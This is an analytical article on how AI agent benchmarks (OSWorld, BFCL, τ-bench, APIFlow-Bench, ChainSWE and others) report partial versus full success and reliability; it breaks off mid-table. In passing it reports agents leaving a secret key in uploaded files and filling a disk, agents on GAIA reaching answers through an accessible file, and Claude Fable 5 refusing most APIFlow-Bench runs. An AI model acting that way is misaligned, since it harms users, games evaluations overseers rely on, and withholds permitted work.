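In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without labeling the score as partial credit or full completion. It must be the partial score, because the same row lists 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which matches that model's partial score in the table above. A reader could easily have thought that Sol completed nearly two-thirds of the tasks. In a separate run by Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark with a grant, Sol earned almost the same partial score, 62.7%, and completed 27.3% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev.

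Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives both scores for three models, each averaged over five runs.

| Model | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post published after that system card, labels its results more clearly than the July table does, as "v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score". Its table gives 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, but no full-completion figures. The post's main text repeats the 72.6% without the label. Steel.dev derives a partial score of 70.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI's statement that the model was 2.1 points below Astra.

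Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of results on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the test. The results are again for the offline set and labelled as partial. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Fable 5.1 83.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. Anthropic refers readers to the Fable 5.2 system card for its methods.

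Outside trackers differ on which score to feature. Epoch AI, a research group, charts full completion and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that score separates them better and matches how OpenAI reported GPT-5.6. As a result, Opus 4.8 is listed at about 21% on Epoch AI's site and about 55% on Steel.dev.

Epoch AI takes its results from the benchmark's official public leaderboard, which can lag behind new models. The *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) kept by Yutori, a company that builds web agents, noted on 3 September that the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June. A chart based on the official leaderboard at that point couldn't have included GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

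### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Claude Opus 5 has at least five published partial scores. Steel.dev lists 70.6% for Anthropic's original result and 68.3% for a run by Snorkel AI. Anthropic's re-run for the Fable 5.1 card scored 75.4%, OpenAI's table lists 70.2%, and Snorkel AI's own leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, lists 77.7%. Three of these results also include a full-completion rate: 31.4% for the Snorkel run on Steel.dev, 39.6% for Anthropic's re-run and 44.3% on Snorkel's leaderboard. The gaps between these results are larger than many of the gaps between rival models.

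One cause is that the test has changed. Yuan and colleagues used a release from 24 June, and a release from 8 August changed some tasks and grading. Anthropic used the August release with later corrections, including fixes to task setup and grading scripts that it had reported to the benchmark's developers. It warns that its results aren't directly comparable with results from earlier releases. Fixing a broken task can turn a failure into a success without any change in the agent. OpenAI used the official settings for its Claude figures and pointed out that Anthropic's tasks and grading were modified.

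The offline set leaves out tasks that need internet access. *RSIAgent* counted 82 tasks in its offline subset, so about a quarter of the test is missing. If the omitted tasks are harder or easier than average, leaving them out shifts every model's score, possibly by different amounts.

Comparing scores from before and after the move to OSWorld 2.1 can be misleading. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on the corrected August release and 83.5% on the 2.1 offline set, while GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 72.6% to 79.5%. Comparing Fable 5.2's 89.3% with Fable 5.1's older score gives a gain of 11.4 points, but the gain in Anthropic's November table is 5.8 points.

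Developers also differ in which runs they report. Anthropic averaged five runs at maximum effort, while OpenAI gives the highest score at any effort level. According to Steel.dev, Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon. Picking the best of several noisy results gives a higher number than averaging them. The number of tasks may also vary. The 44.33% on Snorkel's leaderboard equals 43 out of 97 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 108 gives that percentage, so that run may have left some out.

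Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the safeguards that customers get, which block some requests related to cybersecurity or biology. When a safeguard intervened during an OSWorld task, Fable 5.1 or Fable 5 got zero for the whole task. Each such zero lowers the partial score by up to 0.9 points, and it lowers full completion by the same amount if the model would otherwise have completed the task. Anthropic says this probably reduced both models' scores. Counting these tasks as zero makes sense for customers judging the product, but the resulting scores understate what the underlying models can do.

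### How Fable 5.1's failures cluster

With both scores for the same runs, it is possible to work out how far the agent got on the tasks it didn't complete. Let S be the partial score, F the full-completion rate and m the average credit on uncompleted tasks. Completed tasks earn full credit, so

S = F + (1 − F) × m, and therefore m = (S − F) / (1 − F).

For Fable 5.1, m is (0.779 − 0.417) / 0.583, or about 62%. The uncompleted tasks were missing more than a third of their credit on average, so most were probably not near misses.

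The same two scores show how unevenly the failures were spread across tasks. If every task had 27 equal checkpoints and Fable 5.1 passed each one independently with a probability of 77.9%, it would complete 0.779^27 of the tasks, or about 0.1%. That is less than one of the 108 tasks, but it completed about 45, or 41.7%. To reach that rate with independent checkpoints, it would have needed to pass 96.8% of them.

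Checkpoints vary in weight, tasks vary in how many they have, and the average of 27.25 comes from the June release, so later releases may differ. These complications affect the exact figure but hardly change the conclusion. Even with only ten equal checkpoints per task, an agent that passed or failed each one independently would fully complete about 8% of tasks. Reaching 41.7% would require between three and four checkpoints. The failures were therefore about as clustered as if each task had three or four separate parts that the agent got entirely right or entirely wrong.

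The failures could cluster this way for several reasons. Some tasks are much harder than others, so the agent passes nearly every checkpoint in one and few in another. One mistake can also cause the agent to fail many checkpoints. An agent that misses the email about the expense claim may enter the wrong amount, attach the wrong document and report the wrong total. If a safeguard stops a task, the agent fails every checkpoint in it. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also can't show whether an early error made later ones more likely, because the grader checks only the end state.

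Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of tasks like those a partner gives to a junior lawyer, with a median of 56 grading criteria per task. The model met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them in 19.1% of the tasks. Compared with OSWorld 2.0, its partial-credit score was much higher, but its full-completion rate was less than half as high.

If the 90.8% is an average over tasks, the uncompleted legal tasks met about 89% of their criteria, missing roughly six of 56. The uncompleted OSWorld tasks missed the equivalent of ten of 27 checkpoints. The legal failures were spread more evenly across tasks, although the completion rate would still have been below 1% if each criterion had been met independently of the others. A lawyer would usually get a nearly complete draft with several omissions, while an office worker would get many finished jobs and others with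 large parts missing or wrong.

A partial score alone also gives little indication of how many tasks an agent fully completes. If Fable 5.2's uncompleted tasks on OSWorld 2.1 earned an average of 62% of their credit, as Fable 5.1's did on the earlier test, a partial score of 89.3% would correspond to about 72% full completion. If they averaged 80%, full completion would be about 47%. Both are possible, and the difference would matter greatly to a customer choosing an agent.

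### Progress on a task and a finished task

Yuan and colleagues introduced partial credit because pass-or-fail grading gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that does most of the work but misses a final check. Partial scores help developers see whether a change has improved an agent before the agent can complete many more tasks. Developers can also look at the individual checkpoints to see where the agent gets stuck.

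Partial scores are also less noisy. With 108 tasks, a full-completion rate of 41.7% from one run has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. For a partial score of 77.9%, the standard error can't exceed 4.0 points, and it would be about 2.6 if the scores of uncompleted tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points. Anthropic ran the test five times, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from having few tasks. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 2.5 points in partial score and 2.1 in full completion. Both differences are too small to be convincing on their own, but comparing the models task by task could give a clearer answer.

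Agents can also rank differently on the two scores. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 has a higher partial score at "xhigh" effort than at "high" effort (73.1% against 68.9%) but a lower full-completion rate (33.3% against 36.9%). Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a partial score of 69.6%, lower than that of Opus 5 at "xhigh", but a higher full-completion rate, 39.3%.

For most users, full completion matters more than partial credit. An expense claim with the right amounts but no receipts gets sent back, and a visa application without financial evidence is of little use. Partial credit overstates the value of such work because it counts each checkpoint separately, when the user needs all of them.

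The exception is work that a person will review anyway. If an agent completes 25 of 27 items and reports which two are missing, the person may finish the job in minutes. If it reports nothing, the person has to check all 27, which could take much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The partial score would be 93% in both cases. The agents in Yuan and colleagues' study often failed to check their own results, so users couldn't count on them to point out what was missing.

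Full completion can be too strict a measure, since a harmless formatting difference may fail a task. Yuan and colleagues looked for such cases and loosened the checks or changed the instructions where they found them. Full completion can also be too lenient. Yuan and colleagues report side effects separately from the main scores, so an agent can get credit for work that causes its user a new problem. One agent uploaded a software project but left a secret access key in the files, where others could find it. Another had 398 megabytes of free disk space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

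## Tool calls and customer service: one call, a whole conversation, and success every time

The agents in OSWorld 2.0 work mostly by clicking and editing files, and they get most of their instructions at the start. A customer service agent for a shop or an airline acts through function calls, which are structured requests to the company's software to, for example, look up an order or issue a refund. It learns what a customer wants over several messages, and it should give customers with the same problem the same result.

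In these tests, a turn means one message from the user and the agent's reply. The agent may make several calls before it replies.

### From one call to a conversation

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from researchers at UC Berkeley, began by testing single calls. The model receives a request and descriptions of the functions it may use. If a user asks for flights from Boston to Chicago on 15 March, a correct call might be search_flights(origin="BOS", destination="ORD", date="2026-03-15"). The grader parses the response into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares each part with the accepted answers. A wrong function or a wrong date makes the call incorrect. Because the grader doesn't have to run the function, the test can cover thousands of functions without anyone building the software behind them. Some requests need several calls, and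 for others the right response is to make no call.

Comparing text works less well for a conversation, since different sequences of calls can produce the same booking. The third version of the leaderboard therefore grades results. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, describes 1,000 test cases in areas such as travel booking and file management. The grader checks the state of the simulated systems after the calls and the path the model took. The path matters for lookups because an agent that invents an account balance leaves the system in the same state as one that reads it.

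*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. It reports that leading models choose functions comparatively well in a single turn but perform substantially worse when they must keep track of state across turns or decide whether to call a function at all.

Published scores rarely show the size of that drop for a single model. LLM Stats ranks GLM-4.5 first on all of version 3, with 77.8%. Its *BFCL_v3_MultiTurn* leaderboard covers only the multi-turn cases and ranks MiniMax M2.5 first of two models, with 76.8%. The two scores are similar, but they come from different models and different sets of cases, and neither model is among the current frontier models. When a developer quotes "BFCL" without naming the part, readers can't tell which kind of accuracy it means.

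### The same instructions, all at once or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compares results on the same tasks given all at once and in pieces, which the leaderboard scores don't do. The study split up 600 instructions from existing tests, including function-calling requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. One instruction is a word problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready, and each later message adds a fact. A model that answers before the message about melting arrives will give three hours instead of the correct five.

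GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could try several times without penalty. The table shows how often five of the 15 models got the function-calling requests right. The middle column gives the results when the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

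| Model | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 98.5% | 98.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

The models scored as well with the reworded list as with the original instructions. Revealing the same facts one at a time lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 32 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by more than 60, although Gemini had done slightly better than GPT-4.1 with the original instructions. Across all six kinds of task, which included writing code and summarizing documents, the 15 models' scores fell to an average of 61% of their original level.

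Laban and Hayashi divided this loss into two parts. They ran each instruction ten times and gave every run a score S from 0 to 100. They defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score, and its unreliability as the distance between its 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P90(S) and U = P90(S) − P10(S).

When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi concluded that the models lost mainly reliability and only a little ability.

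This conclusion depends partly on the percentiles. Four of the six tasks are graded pass or fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model solves one of these instructions in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that instruction are both 100. A model could therefore go from ten successes to two without losing any aptitude. Its average score would fall from 100 to 20, so the average is a better guide to how much worse the models became.

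The losses also didn't build up turn by turn the way p^n would predict. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed worse as soon as an instruction was split in two, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the decline to answering too soon. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a complete solution and then relied on it as new facts arrived.

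Restating the facts at the end of a conversation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when the facts were spread over a conversation, 76.6% when a final message restated them all, and 90.9% when the same list was given in a fresh conversation. The model's earlier wrong answers were still in its context when the final message restated the facts, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

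Making the models less random didn't help much either. At a temperature of zero, which makes a model's choice of words least random, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points on complete instructions but stayed at around 30 when the instructions came in pieces. All 15 models are at least a generation old, so current models may lose less, but the experiment isolates the effect of a conversation better than comparing leaderboards does.

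### Business tasks with a user who must be asked

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, tested the effect on office work. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce systems with artificial records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. They wrote 19 kinds of task, such as sending a support case to the right queue or finding an invalid product combination in a price quote, with 100 queries of each kind per company.

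In the single-turn form, the agent, one of nine models, receives the whole query, searches the records and answers. In the multi-turn form, another model plays a user who gives out information gradually, so the agent has to ask for what is missing. The agent may need several searches in either form, so both scores measure multi-step accuracy. Most answers must match the reference answer exactly, but free-text answers get credit for the words they share with it.

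Huang and colleagues summarize their results as a drop from about 58% to 35%. Both figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, but the 58% comes from the consumer company and the 35% from the other company. The scores below compare the model's results within the same company.

| Skill | Business customers, single-turn | Business customers, multi-turn | Consumers, single-turn | Consumers, multi-turn |
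|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following workflows | 83.0% | 54.5% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Querying the database | 57.6% | 38.3% | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| Checking policies | 41.0% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| Searching text | 34.7% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 19.8% |
| Average | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |

The matched drops are 19 points at one company and 28 at the other, so the 23-point drop in the summary is too large for the first and too small for the second. All nine models' averages fell at both companies. GPT-4o-mini lost only two or three points, but it had started at about 20%. Workflow tasks, which follow fixed rules, look ready for automation at 90% accuracy but not at 40%.

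Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations. In nine, the agent never obtained all the information it needed, and in one, the simulated user was at fault. Models that asked more questions also tended to score higher. A model can query a database well and still not notice that it should ask a question first, and a single-turn test does not reveal this weakness.

On two kinds of question that business customers might ask, however, seven of the nine models did better in the multi-turn form, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 6.9% to 26.1%. Some of those tasks have free-text answers, so part of the gain may come from the test awarding credit for shared words.

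### τ-bench and the state of the database

*τ-bench*, the test that introduced pass^k, has no single-turn form. Yao and colleagues use a language model to play a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an item. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, reports that the retail part has 115 tasks, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

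When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. An agent that misunderstands the customer at first can still pass if it corrects itself before changing a record, but an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if it was polite. The comparison can miss violations that leave the records correct, such as looking up an order without first verifying who is asking.

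GPT-4o, which was among the best models available in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks that year. Its retail score fell sharply when a task counted as a success only if all eight attempts at it succeeded.

The successor, *τ²-bench*, adds a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), another training paper. This resembles technical support, where the agent may need the customer to change a phone setting. The agent then has to make its own tool calls correctly and give instructions the customer can follow.

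On the airline part, Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, from a little-known third-party site, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 79.9%, followed by Ling 3.1 Flash with 79.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 79.2%. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are within 1.2 points of the top score. Fable 5 costs about $0.92 per task and Ling about $0.03. Since such different models score so close together, the test probably no longer separates them well.

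Most of Shopot's scores come with standard deviations of one to three points, which indicates that they are averages over several runs. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the chance of success in one attempt, but it puts only loose limits on pass^k. If an agent's average is a, its pass^4 must be between a^4, the value when every task has the same success rate, and a, the value when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Fable 5's 79.9% is therefore compatible with a pass^4 anywhere between 41% and 80%. An airline choosing an agent would need pass^k itself, or the results for each task, to know where in that range the agent falls.

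Single runs are even less informative. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for the original test, lists one run per agent. Claude Opus 4 scored 44% and GPT-4.1 scored 36%, a difference of four tasks out of 50. Princeton has since paused the leaderboard to focus on measuring reliability.

### Princeton's study of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. It excluded the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

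Their protocol runs every task five times. A task's outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent passes every run or fails every run. Four successes and one failure score 0.36, and three successes and two failures score 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues also repeated tasks with reworded instructions and with tools that sometimes failed, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when only the wording changed. An overall reliability score combines these measures with consistency. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA.

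The comparison somewhat favors accuracy, because the reliability scores started higher and had less room to rise. In the results published on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

Outcome consistency also doesn't rise steadily with accuracy. The four most accurate agents on the tracker score from 0.81 to 0.87, and the next ten score from 0.55 to 0.73. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, because an agent that fails nearly every task gets consistent results. Rabanser and colleagues observe that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Small models failing the same tasks repeatedly could also explain some of that pattern.

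We can check how much this matters using the separate results for airline tasks in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The published accuracy and consistency figures fit three runs of each task, although the protocol specifies five. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of 26 tasks. If each task was run three times, the two figures give the exact number of tasks with mixed results and a close estimate of the number the agent passed every time.

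| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 of 26 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points but outcome consistency rose by only 0.034, in line with Princeton's finding. The share of tasks passed in all three runs also rose by at least 19 points. The newer model always passed tasks that the older one always failed, a change that does not raise outcome consistency. For a company that wants every customer served correctly, the improvement was large, although with only 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four points.

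On GAIA, however, Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. These two are among the newest models on the tracker. It has no results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether the finding holds for the current generation.

Results from the first version of the study aren't comparable with the current ones. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent passed three of five runs or four. Agents tested on GAIA could also reach the answers in three ways, including through a file in a folder they had access to. Princeton corrected the formula and closed all three routes.

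### Easy questions, sixteen times

A model can be inconsistent even when a task involves no conversation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered each question in a single reply without tools, so a mistake couldn't affect any later step.

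The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and the models answered each question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would be right 16 times in a row, four times on each variant. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all 16 right averaged 85.8%. Differences between models were also larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind over 16 (63.0% against 92.4%). Refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

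Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were correlated mostly across repeats of the same question. It was right 95.6% of the time. If all 16 answers were independent, it would get them all right with probability 0.956^16, or 49%, but the measured figure was 80.5%. Most of the difference arises because Carbon tended to get a given question always right or always wrong. It had a 93.8% chance of getting one question right four times, where independence would give 83.5%. Its failures on different variants were almost unrelated. If they were fully independent, it would get all four variants right every time with probability 0.938^4, or 77.4%, close to the measured 80.5%.

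Other leading models showed the same pattern. When one of the top 12 failed at least once in a family, it usually failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. These models have the skill but can't apply it to every version of the problem.

Two customers with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words, which makes their requests more like two variants of a question than two runs of it. A pass^k score comes from repeating one task, so it may overstate how consistently an agent would treat such customers.

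Carbon's chance of 16 correct answers rose from 63.1% at low reasoning effort to 80.5% at high effort. The gain was small on questions about pictures, and errors in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers.

The failure rates would be lower on ordinary questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. On a single attempt at the original question in each family, people answered 90.8% correctly, fewer than the best models. Nobody tested whether people could get all four variants right four times.

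## APIFlow-Bench: the same subtasks tested alone and in chains

Scores for single tool calls and for whole conversations usually come from different tasks, but APIFlow-Bench uses more closely matched ones. Postman, which sells tools for working with APIs (the interfaces through which programs send each other requests), released the benchmark in July 2026. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks of the same kind. The models passed 92.9% of their attempts at single subtasks and 74.4% of their attempts at 20-subtask chains, excluding two chains that no model ever passed.

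The independent-step model, which multiplies the success rates of the subtasks, predicts only 41.4%, and the agents did much better than that on chains. But an agent can pass a 20-subtask chain without completing all 20 subtasks, which may explain most of the difference.

### A broken request and a chain of them

Each subtask reads like a message from a developer whose program has stopped working. In one, a nightly job that collects readings from a station fails because its access token has expired. The error message includes the address that issues new tokens. The developer wants the live reading and its reference number, so the agent has to renew the token, repeat the request and report both values. Other subtasks require the agent to repair a request that the system rejects, choose between similar addresses or collect every page of a long list.

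A run passes only if both the state of the system and the final answer are correct. For most tasks, the state check looks in the agent's workspace for a value that the simulated system returns only on the correct path, and traces it back to the response it came from. An outdated address returns a different number, so an agent can't pass by guessing or taking a shortcut. The answer check compares each field of the final answer with the correct one. Postman's launch post, Wan's *APIFlow-Bench*, compares two runs that both fetch the correct reading, 63.5. One returns the reading and the reference number in named fields and passes. The other writes that the reading is "about 63.5", leaves out the reference number and fails.

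An AI model generated the tasks in 13 simulated systems, which Wan and colleagues call worlds. Within a world, each subtask starts from the state where the previous one ended. Postman accepted a subtask only if an AI model solved it in at least three of ten attempts. Eleven worlds have the full 20 subtasks, and the other two have 5 and 14.

In a chain, the agent starts from the world's initial state and receives a single instruction centered on the last subtask. The grader checks the answer and state for that last subtask, plus earlier states that later work depends on. Every model attempted every task five times using the same simple scaffold, with no separate planner or retry logic.

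### From 93% to 74%

Eighteen of the 19 models passed between 88% and 97% of single subtasks. On the eleven 20-subtask chains, the models' pass rates ranged from 43.6% to 72.7%, with a pooled rate of 60.9%.

The 60.9% includes two worlds in which all 19 models failed the 20-subtask chain every time. Postman's reference solution passes both chains, so they are solvable. But the grader checks steps in the middle of these chains that the shortened instruction doesn't mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions omit something necessary or the models aren't good enough. Without the two worlds, the pooled rate is 74.4%, which is probably the fairer figure, although dropping chains because every model failed them would also remove any that were simply too hard.

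### Multiplying the subtask rates

The single subtasks and the chains come from the same worlds, so Wan and colleagues could compare the chain results with the independent-step model. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If the steps were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7% of its runs on those chains, a figure that includes its failures in the two worlds that no model passed.

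For the pooled comparison, Wan and colleagues multiplied together each model's own success rates on the subtasks of each world, so differences between models or worlds can't create a gap by themselves.

| Chains | Predicted by multiplication | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 20 subtasks, all eleven worlds | 35% | 72.7% |
| All models, 2 subtasks, nine worlds | 84% | 84% |
| All models, 20 subtasks, nine worlds | 41.4% | 74.4% |

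Leaving out the two failed worlds raises the observed rate, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the models had done every subtask in those worlds perfectly alone, the prediction for all eleven worlds would be 52%, still below the observed 60.9%. Every model also failed one particular subtask when tested on it alone. If that subtask belongs to one of the nine worlds, the formula predicts zero for that world's 20-subtask chain, which would lower the pooled prediction by at most 11 points.

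Wan and colleagues conclude that the independent-step account doesn't fit their data. The launch post a few weeks earlier had called compounding error "the core issue" in long workflows. In the paper, they suggest instead that a longer chain gives the agent more chances to meet a subtask or final answer it can't handle, and that a model that handles the early part of a world tends to handle the rest.

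The comparison has a serious weakness, because an agent can pass an APIFlow-Bench chain without repeating every intermediate subtask. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same test as a standard for long tasks, and its calculation assumes that the full task requires every stage.

Agents seem to skip many of the subtasks, judging by how few tool calls they make. On the nine worlds, the median passing run of a 20-subtask chain used 14 calls. Renewing the token and fetching the reading takes at least two calls, so 20 subtasks like that would take at least 40.

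A rough calculation shows that skipped subtasks alone could produce the whole gap, without any clustering of errors or recovery from them. The 41.4% prediction corresponds to a success rate of about 95.7% per subtask. If 14 calls were enough for seven subtasks, the formula would predict a pass rate of about 73%, almost exactly the rate Wan and colleagues observed. Nobody has counted how many subtasks the passing runs contained, so the match could be a coincidence.

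Despite this objection, a company still can't estimate how an agent will do on these chains by counting the subtasks and multiplying their success rates, because a chain's official length is a poor guide to how much work it requires. The data don't establish how errors build up over 20 steps that an agent actually has to take.

### Two worlds with most of the failures

On the nine worlds, 219 of 855 runs failed. The agent gave up in only seven of the failed runs. In 169 of them (77%), it reached the correct state and failed only the answer check, because it gave a wrong value, left out a field or didn't return the answer in the required form.

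Nearly all of those 169 failures came from two worlds, where the models passed the 20-subtask chain 4.2% and 17.9% of the time. The counts imply that they passed 615 of 665 runs (92.5%) in the other seven worlds, about the same as their success rate on single subtasks. The two worlds therefore account for almost the entire fall from 93% to 74%.

If each added subtask carried its own risk of failure, success should have fallen in most worlds. The drop was concentrated in some worlds, which is strong evidence that the risk varies greatly between chains. It is weaker evidence about errors within a chain, because the seven easier chains may depend little on the work done in their earlier subtasks.

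It also isn't clear that length caused the failures in the two hard worlds. A 20-subtask chain ends with a different subtask from a 10-subtask chain, and that last subtask might be just as hard by itself. Postman released the transcripts, so other researchers could check how the models did on those two final subtasks alone.

Models differ clearly on at least one of the two chains. In the world with the 17.9% pass rate, the agent must repeatedly renew its access. The results on Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* imply that GPT-5.5 passed this chain in all five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four and Claude Opus 4.8 in three. Five other models in the study passed once, and eleven never did. This chain accounts for GPT-5.5's overall lead of two runs over Opus 4.8, 40 to 38.

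Some of the failures may reflect strict grading. Postman had an AI judge review 935 runs from an earlier set of models. The judge disagreed with the main grader on 202 runs, and 198 of those were runs that the grader had failed but the judge rated as defensible. A missing reference number matters when another program has to read the answer, but it might not matter to a person who only wanted the reading.

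### Five attempts at each task

Across all 467 tasks, the models differed much more in how many tasks they passed consistently than in how many they passed at least once. The share of tasks passed in at least one of five attempts ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share passed in all five ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Wan and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a spread of about seven points in the share passed in all five, compared with the 44 points they found.

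GPT-5.4-mini passed all five attempts on 42.2% of tasks, the lowest rate of any model. It passed 68.5% of individual attempts, so if the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed all five on 15% of tasks. The actual rate was higher because, like GPT-4o on *τ-bench*, it passed some tasks reliably and others seldom or never. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, passed the largest share of tasks at least once. Every model failed the same 18 chains on every attempt, including the two of full length, so none could reach 100%.

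The ranking on the 20-subtask chains is much less certain. Five runs of one chain are not independent tests, so Wan and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole worlds, of which there are only eleven. GPT-5.5 scored 72.7%, with a 90% interval of 45.5% to 90.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 43.6%, with an interval of 23.6% to 63.6%. All 19 intervals overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69.1% at under one cent per run, compared with 17 cents for GPT-5.5, and it is impossible to tell from these data which of the two is better.

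The same uncertainty applies to the pooled figures. With nine worlds, one more chain as hard as the two difficult ones would lower the 74.4% by about six points. The choice of task generator may also have favored some models. Wan names Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator, and Claude models are among those tested, although an OpenAI model scored highest.

Postman has since added other models to the leaderboard. Kimi K3 ties with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 63.6%. Claude Fable 5 scores 16.4% because it refused 42 of the 55 runs. It passed nine of the other 13. The leaderboard's 24 models don't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

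### When every subtask counts

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, avoids the problem of skipped subtasks. It contains 100 chains of real bugs from 54 software projects, averaging 3.04 bugs per chain, and an agent completes a chain only if it fixes every bug. Jin and colleagues tested seven models with three ways of managing their context. In one condition, the agent began work on each bug with all earlier bugs in the chain correctly fixed. In another, it had to build on its own earlier edits, although it started a new conversation for each bug.

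| Code the agent starts from | Bugs fixed | Chains predicted by multiplication | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 58.9% | 20% | 20.0% |
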